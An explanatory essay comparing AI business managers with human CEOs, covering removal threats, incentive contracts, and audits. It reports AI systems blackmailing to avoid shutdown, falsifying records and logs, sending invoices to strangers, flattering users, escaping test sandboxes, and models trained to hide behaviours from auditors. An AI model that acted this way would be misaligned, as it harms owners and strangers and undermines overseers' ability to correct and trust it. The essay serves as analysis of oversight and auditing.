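The threat of removal can also make a CEO focus on the short term. A CEO who works for an owner as impatient as the hotel group's won't propose refitting the rooms, and the owner won't find out what they missed. A board can limit all of these problems by judging plans as well as results, but only if it can tell a good plan from a bad one.

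### Training works without fear

An AI manager learns to do well in a different way from a chief executive. In one common kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and the supplier scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the numbers in the network to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

Suppose a model writes 100 replies to a customer who wants a discount, and 20 of them hold the price. If those 20 score best and the model is adjusted accordingly, it might hold the price in 30 of the next 100 replies, and in nearly all of them after many more rounds. The model doesn't need to want a high score, know it is being scored, or fear the next adjustment. It may also keep holding the price when nobody is scoring it, whereas a coasting CEO might do so only while the board is watching.

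The model's network normally doesn't change while it is running a shop, though a bad month may change the instructions and notes it reads. So a threat of removal can affect an AI manager only through the text it reads, and each of the three conditions is doubtful.

An AI manager can foresee removal only if the warning is still in its context window or its notes. Mona lost track of its own glove orders, so it could have lost a warning too. It is also unclear what an AI manager would lose by being removed. It has no salary or pension, and other copies of the same model will keep running elsewhere. It may be able to check its work more carefully in response to a warning, but only within the computing budget the owner allows.

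Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, in which people who fear for their jobs often try harder. A model threatened with replacement might imitate them, even if it has nothing to lose. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that an owner who wants to use incentives has to find out what "motivates" an AI agent or assume that it responds as people do.

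### Testing a threat on real models

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared that kind of threat with extra resources. The experiment used 60 office tasks with answers that a program could check, 15 each of scheduling meetings, summarising tables, answering questions from several documents, and planning projects. Su ran every task under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. Half the runs had neutral instructions, and the other half had a competitive message saying that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

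Su also varied the resources. In the standard set-up, a small model had one attempt and a limited thinking budget. In the richer set-up, the more valuable tasks went to a larger model with a bigger budget, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed.

| Tasks solved | Standard set-up | Richer set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Threat and bonus | 52 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

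In the standard set-up, the threat made results slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62; if wording had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 62% of the time). The extra resources helped most with scheduling, the hardest group of tasks, where the success rate with neutral instructions rose from 0.60 to 1.00.

Su's conclusion that framing "does nothing" is stronger than the data support. With neutral instructions, the small model failed only six tasks, all in scheduling, so the threat could do little to improve its results. For an improvement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the threat would have had to correct all six failures without causing any new ones. To reliably detect a rise in the scheduling success rate from 60% to 70%, Su would have needed roughly 360 tasks under each wording instead of 15. The experiment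 makes a large benefit unlikely for these models and tasks but can't rule out a modest one.

The threat was also empty, because each run was a separate task in which the model had no job to lose and no earlier warnings to remember. An AI manager that has run a shop for a year and reads in its notes that the owner replaced its predecessor might behave differently. A better experiment would have many copies of a manager run identical shops, tell half of them about a review after which some managers really are replaced, and compare the two groups' profits, refunds and record-keeping over several months.

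The gain from the richer set-up isn't evidence of a sanction effect either. Su assigned resources according to each task's value, not the model's past performance, so the model couldn't gain or lose resources by doing well or badly. The owner seems to have simply bought better work. Computing cost 4.8 times as much on Su's assumed prices, and the value delivered per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. Still, an owner can pay for an AI manager to have more thinking time or a second attempt, but can't add hours to a CEO's day.

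### A simulation in which the response was built in

Su's paper also contains a separate simulation, whose larger numbers are easy to confuse with the experiment's. In it, a program rather than a language model plays an agent that works through 3,000 tasks, and Su's equations determine how hard the agent works in response to bonuses, checks and the prospect of continuing. With the full system of incentives, the value delivered per unit of computing cost rose from 7.09 to 16.67. This shows what would happen if agents responded according to the equations, but not whether they do.

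In Su's simulation, the prospect of continuing hardly mattered. Removing it lowered the return by 0.1%, while removing the part that matched models and resources to tasks lowered the return by 79%. Su's explanation is that bonuses for checked work were already enough to make the simulated agent work, so the prospect of continuing added no further incentive. In theory, that prospect should matter more when checks are weak. In an extra run, however, it raised effort by 2.2% with weak checks and by 4.8% with stronger ones. Su says that the run doesn't support the theory, and that a proper test would need smaller bonuses as well as weak checks.

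### The supplier does have something to lose

A supplier loses money when customers leave and can respond by providing a better model. The supplier meets all three conditions even if the model meets none. This gives owners some leverage, but *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that the freedom to leave at any time can also weaken a supplier's incentives.

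A supplier can send a customer's requests to a cheaper model without saying so. The customer sees only the results and can't be sure whether a bad one came from a cheaper model or from bad luck. The usual remedy is to pay by results, but two common kinds of contract can fail once the customer is free to leave.

One kind of contract pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. When the number of tasks is fixed, this is the cheapest way to make the supplier use the better model. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure, so the supplier is never paid and has no reason to spend money on the better model.

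The other kind pays for each success. A customer who needs only one job done may leave once it succeeds, so the supplier gets one payment whichever model it uses. Velasevic and colleagues give figures for two real models. The stronger succeeds 61% of the time and the weaker 50%, but the stronger costs about 3.4 times as much per attempt. If the weaker model costs $1 per attempt, the supplier spends an average of $2 per success with it and about $5.50 with the stronger. The supplier therefore earns more by using the weaker model and letting the customer wait longer.

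Their solution bases the payment on the whole record. After each result, the contract compares how likely the record would be if the supplier had used the better model or the cheaper one. It pays the supplier more when the evidence favours the better model, no matter when the customer decides to leave.

That evidence can build up slowly. With the same two models, the stronger is 1.22 times as likely as the weaker to succeed and 0.78 times as likely to fail. Six successes in ten, about what the stronger model should achieve, are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the stronger model as with the weaker one. A small shop is also unlikely to get a supplier to accept a contract like this, but a large customer, or a platform that buys for thousands of shops, might.

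### Giving an agent a stake in continuing

Su would like to make the agent itself respond to the prospect of removal. An agent that keeps its memory, builds up a record and earns more computing power or wider permissions has something to lose if the owner resets it. Su claims only that the prospect of this loss might affect the agent's behaviour, not that the agent would feel the loss.

Su's formula can be used to calculate how much an agent must value the future for the threat of removal to make it work hard. Suppose an agent has the bakery CEO's odds, earns 10 credits in a good period, and finds hard work as unpleasant as losing 5 credits. Working hard is then worth 3 credits on average and coasting is worth 4, so an agent that ignores the future will coast. If coasting ends the arrangement for good, the agent will work hard as long as it values the next period at least 25% as much as the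 present one. But the formula assumes that a hard-working agent is never removed. At the bakery chain, hard work still fails one year in five, and if every failure ends the arrangement, the threshold rises to 50%.

A stake like this could backfire, which adds to Kolt's doubts about enforcement. The threat of removal only works on an agent with something to lose, and such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Su accepts that a capable agent could learn to protect its own continuation. Su proposes giving new agents little authority, checking their work in several independent ways, and making a reset easy and possible without the agent's agreement. Su also says owners should combine the system with an explicit requirement that agents accept correction.

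This danger has appeared in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional situations. Some acted against the people they worked for when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, and in some cases they blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. These models had no salary or record to protect, yet they behaved as if they foresaw removal and preferred to avoid it. Instead of doing better work, they tried to stop the owner from removing them.

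The threat of removal encourages managers to avoid it in whatever way seems easiest. The bakery's CEO did so by working hard, but other CEOs fill the board with friends. An AI manager that controls the accounts and writes the reports might find it easier to change the reports. A follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes later simulations in which agents altered records and hid a change to computer code, though they weren't necessarily trying to avoid removal.

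Anthropic has since greatly reduced the behaviour in its original tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests. Training it on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this training data.

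Training on a different dataset, one twenty-eighth the size, matched the 1% result. In this dataset, the AI gave careful advice to people with ethical problems and was not under threat itself. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The less direct training also seemed to carry over better to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. (The next section takes up good behaviour that is confined to tests.)

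Kutasov and colleagues think the models were mostly drawing on stories about AI, many of which feature a machine fighting to survive. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the situation had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the models may have been playing a familiar part, with no lasting wish to continue. A blackmail email would still harm the owner, but this account helps to explain why training on different stories could reduce the problem.

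### Is an indifferent manager safer?

Microsoft has taken the opposite approach to Su's. On 14 September 2026 it released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft was asking for comments on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*) and had not yet used it in training. The draft therefore shows what Microsoft wants but not whether its models will comply.

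The rule about failing a task matters because an AI manager may resist removal even if it has no interest in its own survival. If it is told to make the hotel group profitable no matter what, it may treat a shutdown as an obstacle, because it can't do the task once the owner switches it off. To be safe, it has to care more about letting the owner stop it than about finishing the task.

A manager that accepts shutdown on those terms is safer, but an owner can't motivate it with threats. This matters less than it would with a person. The bakery chain needed a threat because its CEOs would all rather make little effort. An owner of AI managers can choose a model that works well without one, and can pay for more computing when a job needs it. Su's results, though weak, give no sign that a threat would improve performance much.

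Indifference has some drawbacks, because a manager that accepts every shutdown would also accept one from a customer or a thief with a stolen password. Vendo was arguably right to refuse the *Fortune* journalist. The manager should check who is asking and accept removal from the owner.

The threat of dismissal also deters a CEO, who knows without being told that bribing an inspector or selling spoiled food could end their career, from many offences that the board never thought to mention. Training gives a model no such general warning, and a habit it learns from one set of cases may not extend to the next. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a model the reasons behind good behaviour can partly make up for this. An owner who can't deter a model with the threat of removal therefore depends heavily on how well the supplier has taught it those reasons.

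## What removal for poor results cannot detect

An owner who removes managers only for bad results will never remove one whose results are good, however the manager got them. Over time, this rule favours some of the worst managers.

Suppose half of a hundred new CEOs at the ferry line are able and half are weak, and ten of the weak ones falsify their accounts to report a good year every year. The board dismisses everyone who reports a bad year. After one year, 40 of the 50 able CEOs, 16 of the 40 honest weak ones and all ten cheats remain, so the share of cheats has risen from 10% to 15%. After a second year it is about 21%. The rule removes honest weak CEOs faster than able ones, but it never removes a cheat. The same would happen to a hundred AI managers if their owner kept whichever reported the best figures.

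A manager who falsifies results can escape removal, and so can one who harms people outside the company, runs a small risk of a huge loss, does damage that appears years later, or pursues a hidden objective.

### Results that the manager can inflate

If the bakery chain spends $10 million on routine repairs, an honest accountant subtracts all of it from this year's profit. A CEO who calls the repairs an investment can spread the cost over ten years, which makes this year's profit look $9 million higher. In June 2002 the American phone company WorldCom admitted that it had done this with $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April under pressure over a falling share price and large personal loans from the company. The board had therefore lost patience with him before the company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, told it that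 the profits were false.

The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen allows a rough estimate of how much accounting misconduct goes undetected. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, whose false accounts were exposed in late 2001, and about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its clients all needed new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for misconduct, as did journalists and investors. Over the next two years, accounting misconduct that had begun before the scandal came to light about three times as often at former Andersen clients as at other large companies. Andersen's clients don't seem to have been more dishonest than other companies beforehand, which suggests that ordinary scrutiny finds about a third of accounting misconduct, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. That may be too high, because the new auditors probably missed some cases too.

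On that estimate, about 10% of large American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005. Most of these cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the false statements were deliberate. *Fraud Power Laws* puts the share of companies that misreport each year at 10% to 22%.

Jenter and Lewellen found that CEOs were more likely to lose their jobs after a case of misconduct, but they could study only cases that had become public. If two-thirds of cases stay hidden, most CEOs who preside over misconduct face no extra risk of removal.

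AI managers can inflate a measure too. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow a small phone app as much as possible. After failing to place advertisements, it set up a $99.50 campaign with a testing service to recruit 50 people and gave them an incentive to pay for the app, in effect paying people to become customers. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but new revenue stayed at zero. An owner who looked only at the number of users would have seen 8% growth in a day. This scheme was easy to spot because the bank balance fell by exactly $99.50, but in a larger business an owner could mistake the bill for ordinary marketing.

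### Harm that falls on outsiders

A company's profit leaves out costs that other people bear, at least until they complain or sue. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. In early September 2015 the company was preparing to extend the contract of its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, to 2018. American regulators made the cheating public on 18 September, and Winterkorn resigned five days later. The regulators had begun investigating after researchers measured exhaust fumes on real roads. Sales and profit figures would not have given a board a reason to run such tests.

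Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial, published in September 2026, provides a small AI example. Each model had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for faults, and sent so many emails that a mail service blocked its account. It then turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself, and sent 50 invoices for $49 to $599 each to people who had ordered nothing. Its written reasoning raised the possibility that an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". These invoices came to $12,350. Grok 4.5, made by xAI, did the same on a smaller scale, which brought the total to $12,431. Grok also collected about 780 email addresses from public threads where people were looking for work. One of those people complained of getting about three emails a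 day.

Together the seven businesses started with $2,100 and finished with $1,740.20, an average loss of about $51. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok had paid itself. An owner who saw only those figures would have concluded that all seven managers were useless, but would have had no reason to suspect that two of them were billing strangers. Bottleneck Labs found out because recipients of the emails complained. It stopped the runs and voided the invoices.

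Some ways of measuring results would have made Qwen look like the best manager of the seven. Many businesses record a sale when they send the bill, before the customer has paid. On that basis, Qwen had sales of $12,350 in three days from $300 of capital, and an owner comparing the seven might have given it more money.

Each model had only one run, so the trial can't tell us how often Qwen or Grok would do this.

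### Long clean records and rare disasters

For several years the American insurer AIG earned steady fees by insuring banks and investors against losses on bonds backed by home loans. When the housing market collapsed, it owed far more than it could pay, and in September 2008 the US government lent it $85 billion. Before the collapse, AIG's fees looked the same as they would have if the insurance had carried no risk.

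Losses from false accounts are also very uneven. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest 20% of detected misstatements make up 92% of the misstated amount. A board could therefore catch four in five misstatements and still miss most of the misstated amount.

Testing an AI manager many times helps with rare failures, but it takes more runs than one might expect. If the manager fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

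(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the answer is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

A manager that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the failure rate may still be as high as 1% after 300 clean runs.

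| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose the hotel group's new AI manager adds $25 million a year and signs 1,000 contracts a year. Even after 3,000 test contracts without a disaster, it could still average one disastrous contract a year. If each disaster costs $30 million, the owners would then lose a net $5 million a year on average. But more than a third of years would have no disaster, and in those years the manager would look excellent. To be 95% confident that disasters cost no more than $3 million a year on average, the owners would need 30,000 test contracts without a disaster. A single disaster in n test contracts would raise the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate per contract from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

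The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real business. If the owner replays the same quiet morning 300 times, the owner learns almost nothing about a morning when the bank's website is down. Some faults appear only in situations the tests don't include. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards, and an error in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. No number of test runs in a properly sealed environment could have ended with a break-in at a real company.

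A board is much worse off than the owner of an AI manager here. After ten years without a disaster under the same CEO, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26% (3/n is a little too high when n is this small). The board has to wait years for more evidence, while the owner can run thousands of tests. The owner can also learn from other businesses that use the same version of the model. A year without a disaster at 1,000 similar shops is a great deal of evidence, as long as somebody collects it. But one unusual event may trigger the same fault at all 1,000 shops on the same day.

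### Damage that arrives after the review

In January 2018 General Electric announced that it would set aside $15 billion over seven years for insurance policies covering nursing care. It had stopped taking on such policies in 2006. Jack Welch, who ran the company when it took on many of them, had retired in 2001, and his successor, Jeffrey Immelt, had left in 2017. The new CEO, John Flannery, had been in the job for five months at the time of the announcement, and the board replaced him that October. General Electric had other serious problems by then, so the policies may not have been the reason, but the board could no longer dismiss anyone who had been in charge when the company took them on.

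AI systems can also look good during a review and do harm afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory and fresher data. In training, OpenAI already scored the model's replies using several signals, such as whether a reply was correct and safe. One of the changes added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with the reply, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

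Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

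The update had good figures, but some testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong with it. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the model supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and users' comments that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

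Boards seldom reverse a change of CEO that quickly. But a rule such as "roll back if ratings fall" might not have helped, because the ratings had looked good before the release. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If the model praises a user's plan to quit a job and live on savings, the user may click thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision six months later, but the training data will include only the thumbs-up.

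A shop's AI manager could cause the same problem by promising customers whatever they ask for. Satisfaction and sales would rise this month, and refunds would follow next quarter. The owner can partly protect against this by holding back some of the credit for a sale until the refund period ends.

OpenAI also said it would block future releases over its testers' concerns, even if the figures looked good. That policy would have stopped this update. It will also delay some good updates, since testers can be wrong, so OpenAI would need to record how often their warnings prove right.

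### Aims that good results conceal

Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, ran partnerships that did business with Enron and personally made more than $30 million from them. While Enron's reported profits were high, hardly anyone asked whose interests those deals served. A manager's private aim may also cost the company nothing for years. The ferry line's CEO might buy all its fuel from a friend at the market price. The accounts would look normal, but the owners would lose money as soon as another supplier offered cheaper fuel and the CEO turned it down.

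An AI manager with a hidden objective could pursue it at many companies at once without hurting their results. Suppose two wholesalers offer equally good terms on 20% of a shop's orders. A neutral manager would split those orders evenly between them. A manager with a hidden preference for one wholesaler would give it all of them, which would bring it an extra 10% of the shop's orders without reducing the shop's profit. If thousands of shops used the same model, the other wholesaler might go out of business, even though every shop's manager had good results.

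In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) showed that training can give a model this kind of fault. They trained copies of an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The models mostly concealed these behaviours when asked about them directly.

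The researchers put these behaviours in on purpose, and there is no public evidence that any AI manager now running a business has a similar hidden loyalty. But an owner who looked only at profit would not find one if it existed.

### When retraining teaches concealment

Retraining a model after finding a fault doesn't always remove the fault. Suppose an AI manager writes 1,000 emails to suppliers, 100 of which contain a lie, and an automatic checker catches 60 of the lies. The model's vendor retrains it to avoid emails like those 60. Afterwards the checker finds nothing, but the model may still write lies like the 40 that the checker missed.

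The model may have stopped lying completely. It may have stopped lying only in the ways that the checker detects, so that 40 of every 1,000 emails still contain a lie. Or it may have replaced the 60 crude lies with subtler ones. Training makes whatever scores well more likely, and this checker gives all three outcomes a perfect score. In the last two cases the owner is worse off in one respect, because the checker used to catch 60% of the lies and now catches none.

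The owner therefore needs a second check that the supplier doesn't use in training. A person could read 200 emails chosen at random and compare their claims with the facts. If 4% still contain lies, the reader should find about eight. If all 200 are honest, the rate is probably below about 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. Once the supplier trains on the reader's findings, the owner will need another independent check.

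Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar on purpose. Their models at first often admitted to their hidden behaviours, so the researchers rewrote these confessions to leave out anything revealing and trained the models on the new versions. The models then confessed much less often, but they all still showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model. This shows that training can make a model admit a fault less often without removing the fault, but the experiment did not measure how often ordinary retraining does this by accident.

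In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a related problem with methods for making open models forget dangerous information about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Boards face a similar problem. If a board dismisses only the CEOs whose frauds its auditors catch, the CEOs who remain may be better at hiding fraud and will have learned what the auditors look for.

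### Looking past the results

An owner has to examine the manager directly to find faults that do not lead to poor results. One way is an alignment audit, in which investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. But people can take part in such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

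Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used another AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It investigated each of 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, each time questioning the model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations.

The best tool raised that to 58% by giving the model many different pieces of text to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Another tool had the model write what a user might say next. The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers then invented users from Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue to follow. On the two versions that had received the milder training against confession, the investigator found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations with this tool, but rarely without it.

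Models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession were much harder to audit. The average success rate on these models was 22% across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

A clean audit therefore provides only limited reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers trained in each behaviour separately, which may make it easier to find than one that develops gradually. The investigator also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, but a real owner wouldn't know whether there was one to find.

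Investigators can also look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each fragment of text it reads. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one AI model to describe these numbers in ordinary prose and a second to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The pair scored higher when the rebuilt numbers were closer to the originals, so the descriptions had to contain much of the information in the activations.

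Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so. The method could help an owner tell whether a candidate behaves honestly only because it thinks someone is testing it.

The descriptions also helped to explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in another language. A supplier that knows such a cause can correct it instead of training the model against the symptom.

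But the descriptions can contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in several descriptions in a row. An investigator can therefore use the descriptions to decide what to check next, but shouldn't treat a single one as proof.

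Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is working on these tools because investigators have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its models are now based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as saying that this kind of work can show that a model has bad aims, but that failing to find any "tells us little".

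A company's auditors compare what the management says with evidence that the management doesn't control. They ask the bank how much money is in the account and ask customers whether they owe what the books show. An owner can do the same with an AI manager by getting statements directly from the bank and phoning a few customers each month. This would have quickly exposed Qwen's invoices. It wouldn't reveal a hidden preference between two wholesalers with equal prices. The owner would need an audit of the model to find that.

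Boards also hear about problems from people inside the company. Cooper's team at WorldCom knew which entries to question and took its findings to the board. An AI manager may have no colleagues who would do this. A second agent running on the same model may share its faults, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's, and agents may copy each other's cheating. Staff, suppliers and customers can still report problems, as they did in the Bottleneck Labs trial, but only if their complaints reach a person. An owner should publish an address for complaints and make sure the AI manager can't read or answer messages sent there.

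AI audits have some advantages over audits of people. Investigators can ask thousands of fresh copies of a model the same question, and none will remember a previous interview. They can also examine the model's activations, whereas auditors have no comparable way to examine a CEO's thinking. But a business that rents a model usually can't see its activations, because the supplier keeps the model on its own computers. The best tools in AuditBench didn't need activations, though not every supplier allows customers to use those tools either.

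Company auditors also have legal rights to see a company's records, whereas outside investigators of AI systems often depend on what the supplier will show them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 records of what the agents had written and done. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

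The agents had also looked for ways to edit or delete those records, because they believed a scoring system would read them. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators were in much the same position as an auditor whose only evidence is books that management could alter.

An auditor also needs to be independent. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so it had a lot to lose by objecting to the accounts. A supplier that audits its own model has a similar conflict of interest, because reporting a serious fault could delay a release worth far more than $52 million. Small shops can't each afford an audit, but those that use the same model could share the cost of one.
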